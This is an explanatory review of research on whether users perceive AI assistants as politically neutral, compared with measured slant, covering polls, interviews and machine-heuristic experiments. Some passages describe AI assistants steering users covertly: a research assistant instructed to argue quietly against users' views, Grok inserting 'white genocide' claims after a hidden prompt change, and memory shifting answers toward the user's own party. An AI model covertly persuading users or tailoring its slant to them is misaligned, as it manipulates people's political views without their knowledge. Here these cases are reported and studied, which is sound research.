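# Perceived and actual neutrality in users' trust of AI assistants

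## What it means for an AI assistant to be neutral, or to seem so

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them for recipes and computer code, and some also ask about contested topics, which are questions on which informed people disagree, mainly because their values differ. Researchers study whether the answers to such questions favour a side separately from whether users think they do. *Measured slant* is the degree to which answers favour one side according to a stated test, such as putting paired questions from opposite sides to the same assistant. *Perceived neutrality* is a user's judgment that an assistant or one of its answers does not favour a side, and researchers learn about it by asking users. The two may not agree. Most of the evidence on either comes from the United States, where the sides are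 usually Democrats and Republicans, and it may not apply to countries with different parties and disputes.

Suppose someone asks whether their city should cap rent increases. An openly partisan answer might be: "Yes. Landlords have squeezed tenants for years, and the people fighting the cap are the ones who profit." A balanced answer, which gives each side's case comparable space and endorses neither, might be: "A cap helps people who already rent to stay in their homes. It also tends to reduce the number of flats for rent, which hurts people still looking. Which matters more depends on whom you most want to protect." A third answer could be calm in tone but one-sided in its choice of facts: "Economists have studied rent caps in several cities. Some owners respond by selling or converting their flats, so fewer are left to rent. Owners also have less reason to pay for repairs."

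Every sentence in the calm answer is defensible, but a supporter of the cap could fairly complain that the answer never mentions the tenants who would keep their homes. The wording gives the answer a neutral tone, but its content is not neutral. Neutrality of content depends on which facts and arguments the answer includes and how much weight it gives each one, and this is much harder to judge than tone. Researchers have several formal standards for it, which do not always agree. The user's impression of neutrality is separate from both and may depend on the tone, the content, or a belief about machines that the user already held.

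The calm, one-sided answer deserves the most attention because slanted answers in real use seem to resemble it more than the partisan one. Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 American ChatGPT users and sent election questions through those users' accounts. The center's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary analysis, found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When a user's stored history shifted an answer's slant, the shift seemed to come from what the answer emphasised. Tone and sources hardly differed.

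Readers who look for loaded words will miss that kind of slant, and those who look for facts may miss it too. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a survey by the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 60% of US adults were extremely or very likely to consider information factual if it was based on data. That seems a sensible way to tell fact from invention, but it doesn't help with the rent answer, which is accurate but leaves out relevant facts.

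### When the impression and the answer disagree

Crossing the impression with the answer gives four combinations.

| | The answer is neutral | The answer is slanted |
|---|---|---|
| **The user thinks it neutral** | Warranted confidence | Unnoticed influence |
| **The user thinks it slanted** | Unwarranted dismissal | Warranted suspicion |

One answer can sit in two cells at once, since two people may read it differently.

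Unnoticed influence is the more familiar worry. Someone who knows they are reading an advocate can discount the argument or look for the other side's. The calm rent answer gives its reader no reason to do either. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to measure how much such influence moves people. They built their own assistant, let registered voters from three states get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. They instructed one version to argue quietly against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered an opening. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations (SD, a measure of spread that puts effects on a common scale), compared with 0.36 SD after a single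 openly persuasive conversation.

The effect seems to be small largely because the subject often didn't come up: 40% of the people with the stealth version never had a conversation that touched on basic income. Unnoticed influence may therefore matter more than the result suggests. Velez and colleagues also ran a side experiment in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was instructed either to present a more positive view of it or to weigh its pros and cons. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. This looks like the closer comparison for someone who asks an assistant about rent caps, because they have already raised the topic. It is a loose comparison, though, because the figure pools people who noticed the tilt with people who didn't.

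The large effect of the open conversation also suggests that recognising persuasion does not protect people much against it. If so, the unsuspecting reader mainly loses the chance to decide how much weight the argument deserves.

Unwarranted dismissal also does harm. A tenant organiser might read the balanced response, stop at the sentence about shrinking supply, decide that the assistant is biased towards landlords and close the window. The organiser would then miss the one piece of information that might have improved the campaign. Complaints from users like this could also push a company to change a fair answer. Nobody can tell from a complaint alone whether the suspicion behind it is warranted, so someone has to test the answer.

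### Trust, accuracy and reliance

Perceived neutrality is easy to confuse with perceived accuracy, trust and reliance. Perceived accuracy is the belief that the statements in an answer are true. Trust is a readiness to take the source's word. Reliance is acting on the answer, and a very common form of it is not looking any further. A reader could correctly think the calm rent answer accurate, wrongly think it neutral, and sign a petition because of it. The tenant organiser could think it accurate but slanted, and still find it useful as a preview of what the landlords will argue.

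Surveys suggest that some Americans use chatbots without trusting them much. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how much of the time people can trust information generated by AI, 76% answered "hardly ever" or "only some of the time". Yet 42% of US adults search for information with chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Those figures add up to more than 100%, so the two groups must overlap unless the surveys reached very different populations. Among Americans who get news from chatbots, about half told Pew that they at least sometimes come across news there that they think is inaccurate, and only 24% find it easy to work out what is true. In an AP-NORC survey, only 20% of adults said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

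Of the half of US adults who don't use chatbots, 45% told Gottfried and colleagues that doubt about the accuracy of the information was a major reason. But none of these questions was about whether chatbots take sides. A person can distrust an assistant because it invents court cases and still regard it as impartial, since errors need not favor a side. Low trust is therefore poor evidence that people doubt an assistant's neutrality.

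Opinions about "AI" may also be a poor guide to how people treat the assistant they use every day. During the four weeks before the experiment proper, average trust in the assistant Velez and colleagues built rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, outstripping the same people's trust in AI in general. Such a rise is good only if the trust is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with how reliable and even-handed the source is on the question asked.

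### Where slant can enter

An assistant can acquire a slant that nobody chose. Its language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text, so it most readily produces the framings that are common in that text. People who publish more therefore have more influence on the model. Companies then have raters compare possible answers, and train the model further to produce the kind the raters prefer. The raters' politics can affect which answers they prefer, and so can the company's guidelines. Raters may favour answers that fit their own views without intending to, because those answers seem better to them. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much either stage contributes to a given assistant's slant.

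A provider can also slant an assistant more deliberately, through hidden instructions. The company places a system prompt before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, to set how the assistant should behave. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about other things, from baseball to sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. Users noticed at once because the claims were so out of place. An instruction to stress some arguments over others, and only when the subject came up, would have been far harder to spot.

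In the basic income experiment, Velez and colleagues used a quieter instruction, telling their assistant to raise the subject at most once in a relevant session. They also had another model check each insertion, and if it judged one in a reply's closing paragraph to be forced, they cut that paragraph before the participant saw it. The results were lopsided in a way they had not asked for. The assistant worked in arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it. It often argued for the policy without mentioning trade-offs, but its case against often began by granting the benefits. That may reflect the subject or the models' training. Either way, equivalent instructions to argue for and against the policy did not produce equal and opposite slants, so reading a system prompt is not enough to tell how far the answers lean.

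Many assistants now search the web before they answer, so whatever the retrieved pages stress or leave out can pass into the reply. The States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI, when given common voter questions, connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time. This finding is about quality, and a poor source need not be partisan, but it does show how much can depend on which page the search returns.

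The last route is personalization. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, including details that the user never asked it to remember. CITP tested the effect by sending each question four times from each participant's account, twice with this memory on and twice with it off. The repeats were needed because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary by chance. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which setting had produced it. An answer with memory on differed from one with memory off by 0.12 SD more than two memory-off answers differed from each other. With memory on, answers also moved towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 SD.

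These shifts are small, the first about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. They may understate the effect a little, since a model often has access to a user's name and rough location even with memory off. The shifts also complicate the question of whether ChatGPT as such is neutral. Auditors usually query the model through a programming interface with no user history, so the slant they measure differs slightly from the slant any particular person gets.

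### How many people ask assistants about politics

Estimates of the share of Americans who use AI for election information range from 8% to 40%. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults on 12–18 October 2026 and found 8%, according to the local news site Fingerlakes1.com (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Two or three weeks earlier, AP-NORC had polled 2,140 adults and found 21%, according to Labow (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

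The wording explains much of this. Pew's 8% are people who said they were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections. AP-NORC's 21% had used *or planned to use* AI, a broader word than "chatbots", to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue. For narrower purposes, AP-NORC's numbers fell to 12% for finding out how to vote and 10% for deciding whom to vote for. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) covers a different population, registered voters, and puts the share likely to seek information from chatbots at 15%.

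The 40% figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, as cited by CITP. A broad enough question can produce a number that high. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally. About 24% use them to check something they saw or heard, and 23% to learn more about a current issue.

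According to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2% of US adults get news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely. The share who get news this way is 25% if the "rarely" group counts and 9% if it doesn't.

All of these figures probably miss people who come across AI without looking for it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. Anchor Change's *voters are using ai to fact check* points out that a voter who gets an answer about a candidate this way will think they just Googled it. That voter may well tell a pollster that they have never used AI for politics.

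Political use looks much rarer as a share of conversations than as a share of people. In the basic income experiment, researchers told the assistant to bring up the policy at every natural opening and paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Over eight weeks, the assistant raised the subject in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when arguing for the policy and 1.8 when arguing against it.

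## How many people regard AI assistants as impartial

Some people regard AI assistants as impartial, but nobody has a good count of them. Interviewers have met users who call chatbots neutral. Pollsters have asked thousands of Americans how much they trust AI, but they seem to have rarely asked whether chatbots take sides. The closest recent question was about AI "decisions", and about a third of American adults said they trust AI to make unbiased ones.

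### What regular users told interviewers

*Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that some chatbot users worried about bias in chatbots, while others thought chatbots were less biased than other sources. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed 53 people for the study in October 2025, 27 in the US and 26 in India. All of them used chatbots at least once a week. For an hour, they shared their screens and talked through what they were doing.

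Several of the Americans called chatbots unbiased because they pull from news sources with different points of view. Others based this judgment on a belief about machines. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, the chapter on how interviewees judge sources, one American reasons that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so can't give biased information. Many of the Indian interviewees saw chatbots as neutral aggregators. One called them "nothing but a library", and another used the AI search tool Perplexity to get away from the "one-sided opinions" of officials and news channels.

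Citing many outlets is weak evidence that an answer is neutral, since it can cite five and take nearly everything from one. Only one of the 53 interviewees raised this problem, an American who wondered how much of an answer came from Fox News and how much from CNN. Most took links as proof of accuracy and seldom opened them.

Interviews like these can't show how common a view is. According to CNTI's *About This Study*, the researchers recruited for variety, turned away anyone who didn't follow the news at least somewhat closely, and generally reported any theme that three people in one country shared. "Several Americans" could therefore be three or four. The researchers also say their own affinity for journalism may have coloured the conversations. Interviews are still a good way to learn what people mean by "unbiased", and watching people's screens shows habits they describe badly from memory.

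A smaller set of interviews shows why such samples should not be taken to represent the public. Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, described twenty interviews to a panel that Columbia Journalism Review covered. All twenty participants preferred getting information from AI to going directly to a news publisher, and participants described AI platforms as less biased. But when Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults in August 2025, fewer than 1% said they would rather get news from chatbots than from other sources. Some of the gap may exist because "information" is broader than "news".

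### Polls that ask about bias

The most direct survey question on this is already dated. Imagining the Digital Future (2024), a research centre at Elon University, asked Americans whether chatbots are mostly fair or mostly biased when they answer questions about politics and public policy. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents said they were not sure, which was sensible because only 23% of adults had ever used a chatbot at the time.

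By February 2026 about half of U.S. adults were using chatbots, and 24% used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). Fewer people would probably be unsure if asked the same question today, though it is hard to guess which answer they would now choose. Many would still have little experience to base an answer on. In Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* (2025), 53% said they never use large language models to inform themselves about politics, and another 14% did so less than once a month.

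The nearest recent substitute is a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 adult citizens from its opt-in panel, conducted between 31 March and 2 April. The poll included a question on how much they trust AI to "make unbiased decisions".

| | A great deal or a fair amount | Not much or not at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All adults** | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| **Democrats** | 35% | 54% | 12% |
| **Independents** | 28% | 59% | 14% |
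| **Republicans** | 37% | 53% | 10% |
| **Aged 18–29** | 39% | 51% | 10% |
| **Aged 65 and over** | 22% | 59% | 19% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is too small to be meaningful, given a margin of error of 3.8 points for the whole sample and more for each party. Republicans might have been expected to be warier, since Harrison (2025) reports that people from both parties perceived a left-leaning bias when they rated answers on contentious topics. Perhaps a general question about AI makes people think of the technology rather than any particular answer about abortion or taxes. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 35% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount, and Republicans were more likely to trust it than Democrats or independents.

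In the spring poll, 47% trusted AI to provide accurate information, while 32% trusted it to make unbiased decisions. If the public thought of AI as error-prone but even-handed, the second figure should be the higher one. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because one item is about information and the other about decisions. A "decision" may suggest hiring, a loan or parole, and Americans are much less comfortable with AI when it makes decisions about them, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Someone could find a chatbot's account of rent caps fair and still answer "not much" to the question about decisions. The word "unbiased" is also ambiguous, since some respondents probably thought of race or sex and others of party. The wording probably makes 32% too low an estimate of how many people think chatbots answer fairly, but the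 size of the error is unknown.

Some researchers combine beliefs about bias and accuracy into a single score, which makes the two impossible to separate afterwards. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2024), in *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, surveyed about 1,000 Germans in 2022 and another 1,000 in 2023. They asked how far people agreed that an AI performing a task is "unbiased", "error-free", "objective" and "accurate". The four answers form a scale measuring the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that something has such qualities because it is a machine. Someone who thought AI was accurate but biased would get the same middling score as someone who thought it was objective but full of errors. Scores fell slightly after the release of ChatGPT, but too little to matter much in practice.

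Many people may not have thought about AI bias. YouGov also asked about fifteen possible harms of AI, showing each respondent a random ten. Respondents were least likely to be very concerned about "the reinforcement of societal biases" (37%) and most likely to say they were not sure how concerned they were about it (19%), while 56% were very concerned about "the spread of political propaganda". People seem to worry more about what someone might do with AI than about bias in the AI itself.

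### Less biased than whom?

People rate AI more favourably when a question asks them to compare it with humans. In 29 of the 32 countries that Ipsos (2024) surveyed, the people who thought humans more likely than AI to discriminate against others outnumbered those who thought the opposite. But people who consider AI less biased than humans do not necessarily consider it unbiased. Someone who regards most newspapers as propaganda, for example, can call a chatbot less biased and still think it has a considerable slant. Many of CNTI's interviewees had a similarly low standard of comparison, since they distrusted the news media in general, apart from the outlets they used.

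People can also think a machine is less prejudiced than a person and still prefer the person. Of the Americans in YouGov's spring poll, 10% thought AI was better than professionals at judging court cases, and 57% thought it was worse. For choosing job candidates, the shares were 12% and 50%. Impartiality matters a great deal in both jobs, so many of the respondents must doubt that AI is impartial or think it lacks something else the work requires. Respondents to the German surveys also tended to prefer a human when asked who should write about politics.

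The result also depends on which alternatives the pollster offers. In May 2026, Caucus AI and the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters whether AI tools or the candidates themselves give more accurate information about political candidates. Candidates were chosen by 36% and AI tools by 14%, even though candidates have a strong interest in the answer. Another 14% rated the two equally, and 36% said that neither was accurate. Among independents, 56% chose "neither". Without that option, many voters would have had to favour a source they didn't believe, and the poll would have found more apparent trust in AI, in candidates or in both.

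### Frequent users trust AI more

Surveys of the whole public combine daily users of AI assistants with people who have never used one, and these groups trust AI at very different rates. In November 2025 NORC asked 1,090 adults, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never use AI. The gap also appears outside the US. In 2026 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reported that 44% of chatbot users across its international survey trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

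Neither question mentions bias. But users trust an AI assistant's information much more than the general public does, so they are probably also more likely to regard AI as impartial.

NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other. This is plausible, but a single survey can't separate the effect of using AI from the tendency of people who already trust it to start using it. That tendency may well explain most of the gap in trust between daily users and non-users. Velez and colleagues found that their participants' trust rose over four weeks, but by far less than the gap between a typical non-user and a typical daily user. However, four weeks is a short time, and the participants were volunteers who had already agreed to use a chatbot.

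Even heavy users can have a negative view of AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, asked how AI will affect the accuracy of online news and information over the next ten years. Among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 19% expected a positive effect and 49% a negative one. Yet most of the frequent users in NORC's survey trusted the information they got from AI. These findings are compatible if people are thinking of different things. A heavy user may rely on ChatGPT to explain a ballot measure and also expect other people's AI fakes to make the rest of the internet less reliable.

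Polls conflict partly because they classify partial trust differently. NORC counts "some trust" as trust, and so finds that half of adults trust AI's information. The 76% who appear to distrust it in the Quinnipiac University poll include everyone who thinks they can trust it "only some of the time". A person with moderate confidence in AI would therefore be counted as trusting it in the NORC poll but not in the Quinnipiac one.

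### The most the figures allow

No survey here gives the share of users who think their assistant is impartial, but YouGov's spring poll allows an upper estimate of a similar figure. About 65% of the Americans it polled said they use AI tools at least occasionally, and 32% said they trust AI a fair amount or more to make unbiased decisions. Even if everyone in the second group used AI, they would make up just under half of users. The true share is presumably lower, because some people who never use AI must trust it too.

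The 32% ceiling is too high to show whether most regular users regard AI as impartial or only a minority do. About 37% of respondents use AI at least weekly, and in principle nearly all of the 32% could be among them. CNTI's interviewees were divided, which is compatible with either possibility.

Few people seem to firmly believe that AI is impartial. Only 8% of Americans trust AI "a great deal" to make unbiased decisions, and another 24% trust it "a fair amount". We don't know how many would say the same of a chatbot's answers on contested topics, because the only poll on almost exactly that question is from 2024 and most of its respondents were unsure. The interviews in India show that some regular users see chatbots as neutral, but not whether those users are typical.

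## The machine heuristic and the belief that machines have no motives

The American who told CNTI that chatbots "don't have an opinion" was reasoning from what a chatbot is rather than from any answer it gave. For almost twenty years, researchers have explained judgments like this one by the machine heuristic. In some experiments on it, people consider a source less biased when they believe it is an AI. In others, the label makes no difference, and in one of the newest, people found the supposed human more neutral. Much of this variation seems to depend on which human the AI is compared with.

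### From cue to judgment

Sundar (2008) developed the theory in *The MAIN Model*, an account of how young people judge information online. A news item may reach a reader in an email from a friend, who found it on a message board, where someone had copied it from a newspaper. The reader can't easily tell which of these sources to trust, and Sundar argued that people then rely on cues from the technology. MAIN stands for the four features of digital media that supply these cues: modality (text, sound or video), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity and navigability.

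The machine heuristic comes under agency. A cue that the source is a machine, such as a label or a plain, mechanical-looking interface, brings to mind the stereotype that machines are objective and have no ideology. The reader then applies the stereotype and concludes, for instance, that a computer's choice of news stories must be "objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". This happens only if the reader notices the cue, the stereotype comes readily to mind, and it seems relevant to the judgment. The cue won't affect someone who skips the byline or has never thought of machines as fair.

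Most people don't notice when they use the machine heuristic. According to Sundar, they can seldom say why they accept a message and simply feel that it is credible. If so, asking users why they trust an assistant will not reliably show whether they are relying on it.

Sundar's evidence was an experiment he published with Nass in 2001. Participants read the same online news stories but were led to believe that different sources had chosen them. They rated the stories' quality higher when they thought a computer had chosen them than when they thought news editors had. Sundar said this was probably due to the machine heuristic. That is a fair guess, but the ratings were of quality, and Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, notes that the same experiment found no such difference in credibility. Participants also liked the stories most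 when they thought "other users" had chosen them, even though other users have opinions.

A later experiment tested whether the stereotype itself was the cause. In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) had 160 people book a flight through a chat agent that was either a machine or supposedly a human. The agent then asked for their credit card details, and people were more willing to give them to the machine. This preference came mainly from participants who already believed machines were superior, as measured by their agreement with five statements. The type of agent made no difference to the others. The theory predicts this pattern, since a cue can only trigger a rule that a person already holds. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the experiment measured what people said they would do and did not require them to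 hand over their card numbers.

But the rule in that experiment was that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. Penn State's explanation is that machines don't gossip or try to take anyone's money. This resembles the belief that machines have no politics, because both assume that machines have no motives. However, a person can trust a cash machine with their PIN without having any view on whether it is impartial.

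The concept has since broadened further. In an article also called *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) describe it as an assumption that machines perform better. They developed a standard seven-item scale for it, basing the items partly on 270 people's answers to open-ended questions and testing them in two further surveys of 448 and 411 people. They also identified six groups of words for machines that contribute to the belief: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Only "fair" is obviously related to neutrality, and a person could presumably score high because they think of machines as fast and expert.

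Sundar also expected the heuristic to weaken when an interface seems human, because people then respond to it as they would to a social being. The theory dates from a time when the machines in question sorted headlines, and it is unclear how far the heuristic weakens with ChatGPT, which has no face but chats, apologises and remembers personal details.

### Automated news and the missing byline

The first machines to write for the public produced short reports on sport, weather and share prices. Researchers could use these reports to test the theory by showing everyone the same article and changing only the byline. Any difference in the ratings must then come from beliefs about the author.

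Some early results supported Sundar. In Waddell's 2019 experiment, political stories under the names of Fox News and MSNBC seemed less biased, and therefore more credible, when they had an automated byline. In a similar experiment on fiscal policy, only strong conservatives saw less bias when a human and a machine shared the byline. Cloudy, Banks and Bowman found that readers who thought an AI had written a story about abortion considered the source less biased. This reduced the hostile media effect, in which people on both sides of a dispute see the same coverage as biased against them.

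Other experiments found no difference or a preference for the human. Summaries of this research don't quite agree. Waddell describes Graefe and Bohlken's meta-analysis of 12 experiments as finding no difference in credibility. *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) cites the same meta-analysis and a newer one as evidence of a small but significant preference for human news.

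Waddell suspected two reasons for the inconsistent findings. Many studies never checked whether readers had noticed the byline, and many used topics too dull to raise suspicions of bias. To test both ideas, Waddell recruited 820 Americans in July 2023 and gave them a report on the weather or the stock market. Half of them read only the figures. The others also read a contentious interpretation, either that the heat was evidence of climate change or that President Biden's policies deserved credit for the rising market. The byline named either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter", and half of the participants had to look at a notice about the author for five seconds before reading.

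About 98% of readers who saw the notice could later say whether the author was human, compared with no more than 53% of those who didn't see it. Half of the participants in any earlier experiment that relied on a byline alone may therefore have missed the cue, and many AI labels on real websites probably have the same problem.

Noticing the machine byline did not make the story seem fairer, though. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the article's bias at 3.11 when the byline named an algorithm and 3.22 when it named a person, a difference well within chance. The algorithm had no particular advantage on the contentious versions either. The label lowered trust slightly, from 4.96 to 4.69, almost entirely among readers who had seen the notice. The articles were still fairly mild, and average bias ratings were already near 3, which left limited room for a machine to be rated less biased than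 the reporter. An article about abortion might have produced a different result, as one did for Cloudy and colleagues.

### The same argument from ChatGPT and from a person

The best recent support for the theory comes from experiments in which people read an argument against their own position. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four such experiments, all preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their hypotheses or analyses in advance. The published version lists 2,061 participants, and the conference version, which gives results for each experiment, lists slightly more. In each experiment, supporters of a policy read a case against it and opponents read a case for it. The researchers prepared the messages themselves (Walsh, 2025, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*) and varied only what they said about the source.

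The first two experiments were about universal healthcare. In one, participants believed the message came from either ChatGPT or another participant. In the other, they believed it came from either ChatGPT or an expert on the topic. Higher numbers mean participants saw more of the quality being rated.

| What participants believed about the source | Biased | Informative | Intent on persuading |
|---|---|---|---|
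| **ChatGPT (first experiment)** | 4.14 | 6.16 | 5.17 |
| **Another participant** | 4.64 | 5.30 | 5.59 |
| **ChatGPT (second experiment)** | 4.21 | 6.35 | 5.26 |
| **An expert** | 5.06 | 5.82 | 6.54 |

ChatGPT did better on every measure, and all six differences were statistically significant. Its own ratings changed little between the experiments, while the human's changed much more. Participants thought an expert more informative than a fellow participant, but also more biased and far more intent on persuading them. ChatGPT's advantage in seeming unmotivated tripled, from 0.42 to 1.28, and nearly all of the increase came from suspicion of the expert. The experiments had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ChatGPT benefited less from a belief that it has no motives than from a low opinion of people who argue about healthcare. Participants also thought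 ChatGPT had some wish to persuade them, since its rating on that measure was only modestly below the fellow participant's.

The third experiment used an argument about vaccination, attributed either to Bard, an early Google chatbot, or to a social media influencer. Participants again thought the AI was less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading. They also felt more receptive to its argument and were more willing to share it and to look for more information. The fourth experiment dealt with gun control and compared PaLM 2, another Google model, with an advocacy group. Participants were again more receptive to the AI, and they felt a little warmer towards people on the other side, rating them 40.5 on a feeling thermometer after the AI's message and 36.0 after the advocacy group's.

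The influencer and the advocacy group are weak comparisons. Advocacy groups exist to persuade people, so it was reasonable to think one more intent on persuasion than a language model. The expert is a fairer comparison, and the experiment that used one shows the same pattern.

Lu and colleagues treat the three perceptions as separate ways in which the label makes people more open, and the three can vary independently. A landlord chatting with a neighbor may be biased about rent caps without trying to change the neighbor's mind. A student in a debating contest is trying hard to persuade, but may have been assigned that side at random. A landlords' association may know a great deal about the rental market without being any less biased. Only perceived bias is the opposite of perceived neutrality. If people listen to ChatGPT mainly because it seems well informed, their openness is weak evidence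 that they think it impartial.

In the vaccination experiment, Lu and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which checks whether a label shifts a perception and whether that perception is associated with the outcome. All three perceptions seemed to account for part of the effect. But the researchers measured the perceptions rather than varying them, so the causal order is uncertain. Participants may have rated the source favorably because they found its argument reasonable. Varying one perception at a time would give stronger evidence, for example by telling some participants that ChatGPT had instructions to persuade them.

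People who feel more receptive may still not change their minds, and these experiments provide only preliminary evidence that they do. The quality of the argument doesn't explain the greater openness, since everyone read the same one. Tormala told Walsh that the research is "agnostic" about whether the information is accurate, and that AI labels could help misinformation spread as easily as they help people hear the other side.

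### Experiments in which the human does as well or better

If people listen more openly to an AI, an AI label might make arguments more persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested this on 1,601 Americans in 2024. Each participant read an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes or importing prescription drugs. Some believed it came from an expert AI model, others believed it came from a human policy expert, and a third group got no information about the author.

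The messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference. Messages with the AI label did about one point worse than those with the human label, with a margin of error from almost three points worse to slightly better. Participants noticed the labels, and 92% of those who saw one believed it. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. However, messages with the AI label persuaded older participants less than those with the human label.

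This doesn't directly contradict Lu and colleagues, because Gallegos and colleagues didn't ask whether the source seemed biased. They also deliberately chose policies that few people feel strongly about. A reader who has no position on drug imports has little reason to suspect a policy expert of opposing them, so there is little suspicion for an AI label to reduce. The label might matter more on a topic like abortion.

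Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, studied strongly held beliefs. They had 955 participants describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly founded belief and then discuss it with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against it with facts. Half of the participants thought they were talking to an AI and half to an "expert". Under both labels, confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs. Making the model sound more human did not change the size of these drops either.

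The word "expert" doesn't specify what kind of expert, which weakens the test. Of the participants who saw it, 45% later wrote about their partner in a way that showed they thought it was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that participants were persuaded by the facts and not by any appearance of impartiality.

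The result that is hardest for the theory to explain comes from Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited people in the US and the UK who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and who each believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. The final sample was 554 people. Participants in the two main groups debated their theory for three rounds with the model Claude Sonnet 4. One group knew they were debating an AI, while the other thought they were debating a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers supported this story with delays, spelling mistakes and "office hours".

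Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points among participants who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the reverse, partly because of the machine heuristic. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, by about half a standard deviation, and as a greater threat to their freedom to decide. The difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the difference in persuasion.

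Caution is warranted because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the human-label group more trusting. They also had the model write in a casual, human style under both labels, which may have seemed odd or rude coming from an AI. By Sundar's account, a human style should also weaken the machine heuristic, although Boissin and colleagues found that style made no difference.

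The choice of humans may matter more than either. A trainee social worker has no obvious stake in an argument about vaccines, whereas Lu and colleagues compared their AI with an influencer, an advocacy group and an expert who was arguing the other side of a polarised issue. The AI seemed fairer than a human who looked partisan, but this advantage disappeared or reversed when the human looked harmless. This interpretation relies on comparing separate experiments that also differ in topic, date and outcome. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI, which is also plausible, given that Bard and PaLM 2 date from the first years of chatbots.

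People do seem to listen to sources they consider impartial, and this part of the theory holds up even here. Participants who thought their partner was neutral changed their minds more, and Waddell's readers likewise found an article more credible the less bias they saw in it. The experiments differ on whether being a machine makes a source seem impartial.

A correlation in the opposite direction shows how hard it is to settle this without random assignment. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that participants in online debates moved closer to their opponent's position when they believed the opponent was an AI. They may have been more open to a machine, or they may have found themselves agreeing and then decided that only a machine could have argued so well.

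### When people prefer a human anyway

*Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to rely on an algorithm where one would rely on a person, and *algorithm appreciation* is the opposite tendency. Aversion is strongest after people have seen the algorithm make a mistake, according to Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*. It is also common when people think a task requires understanding context, intentions or morals, as in medicine and ethics. A conversation about one's own fears of a vaccine involves a good deal of both medicine and ethics.

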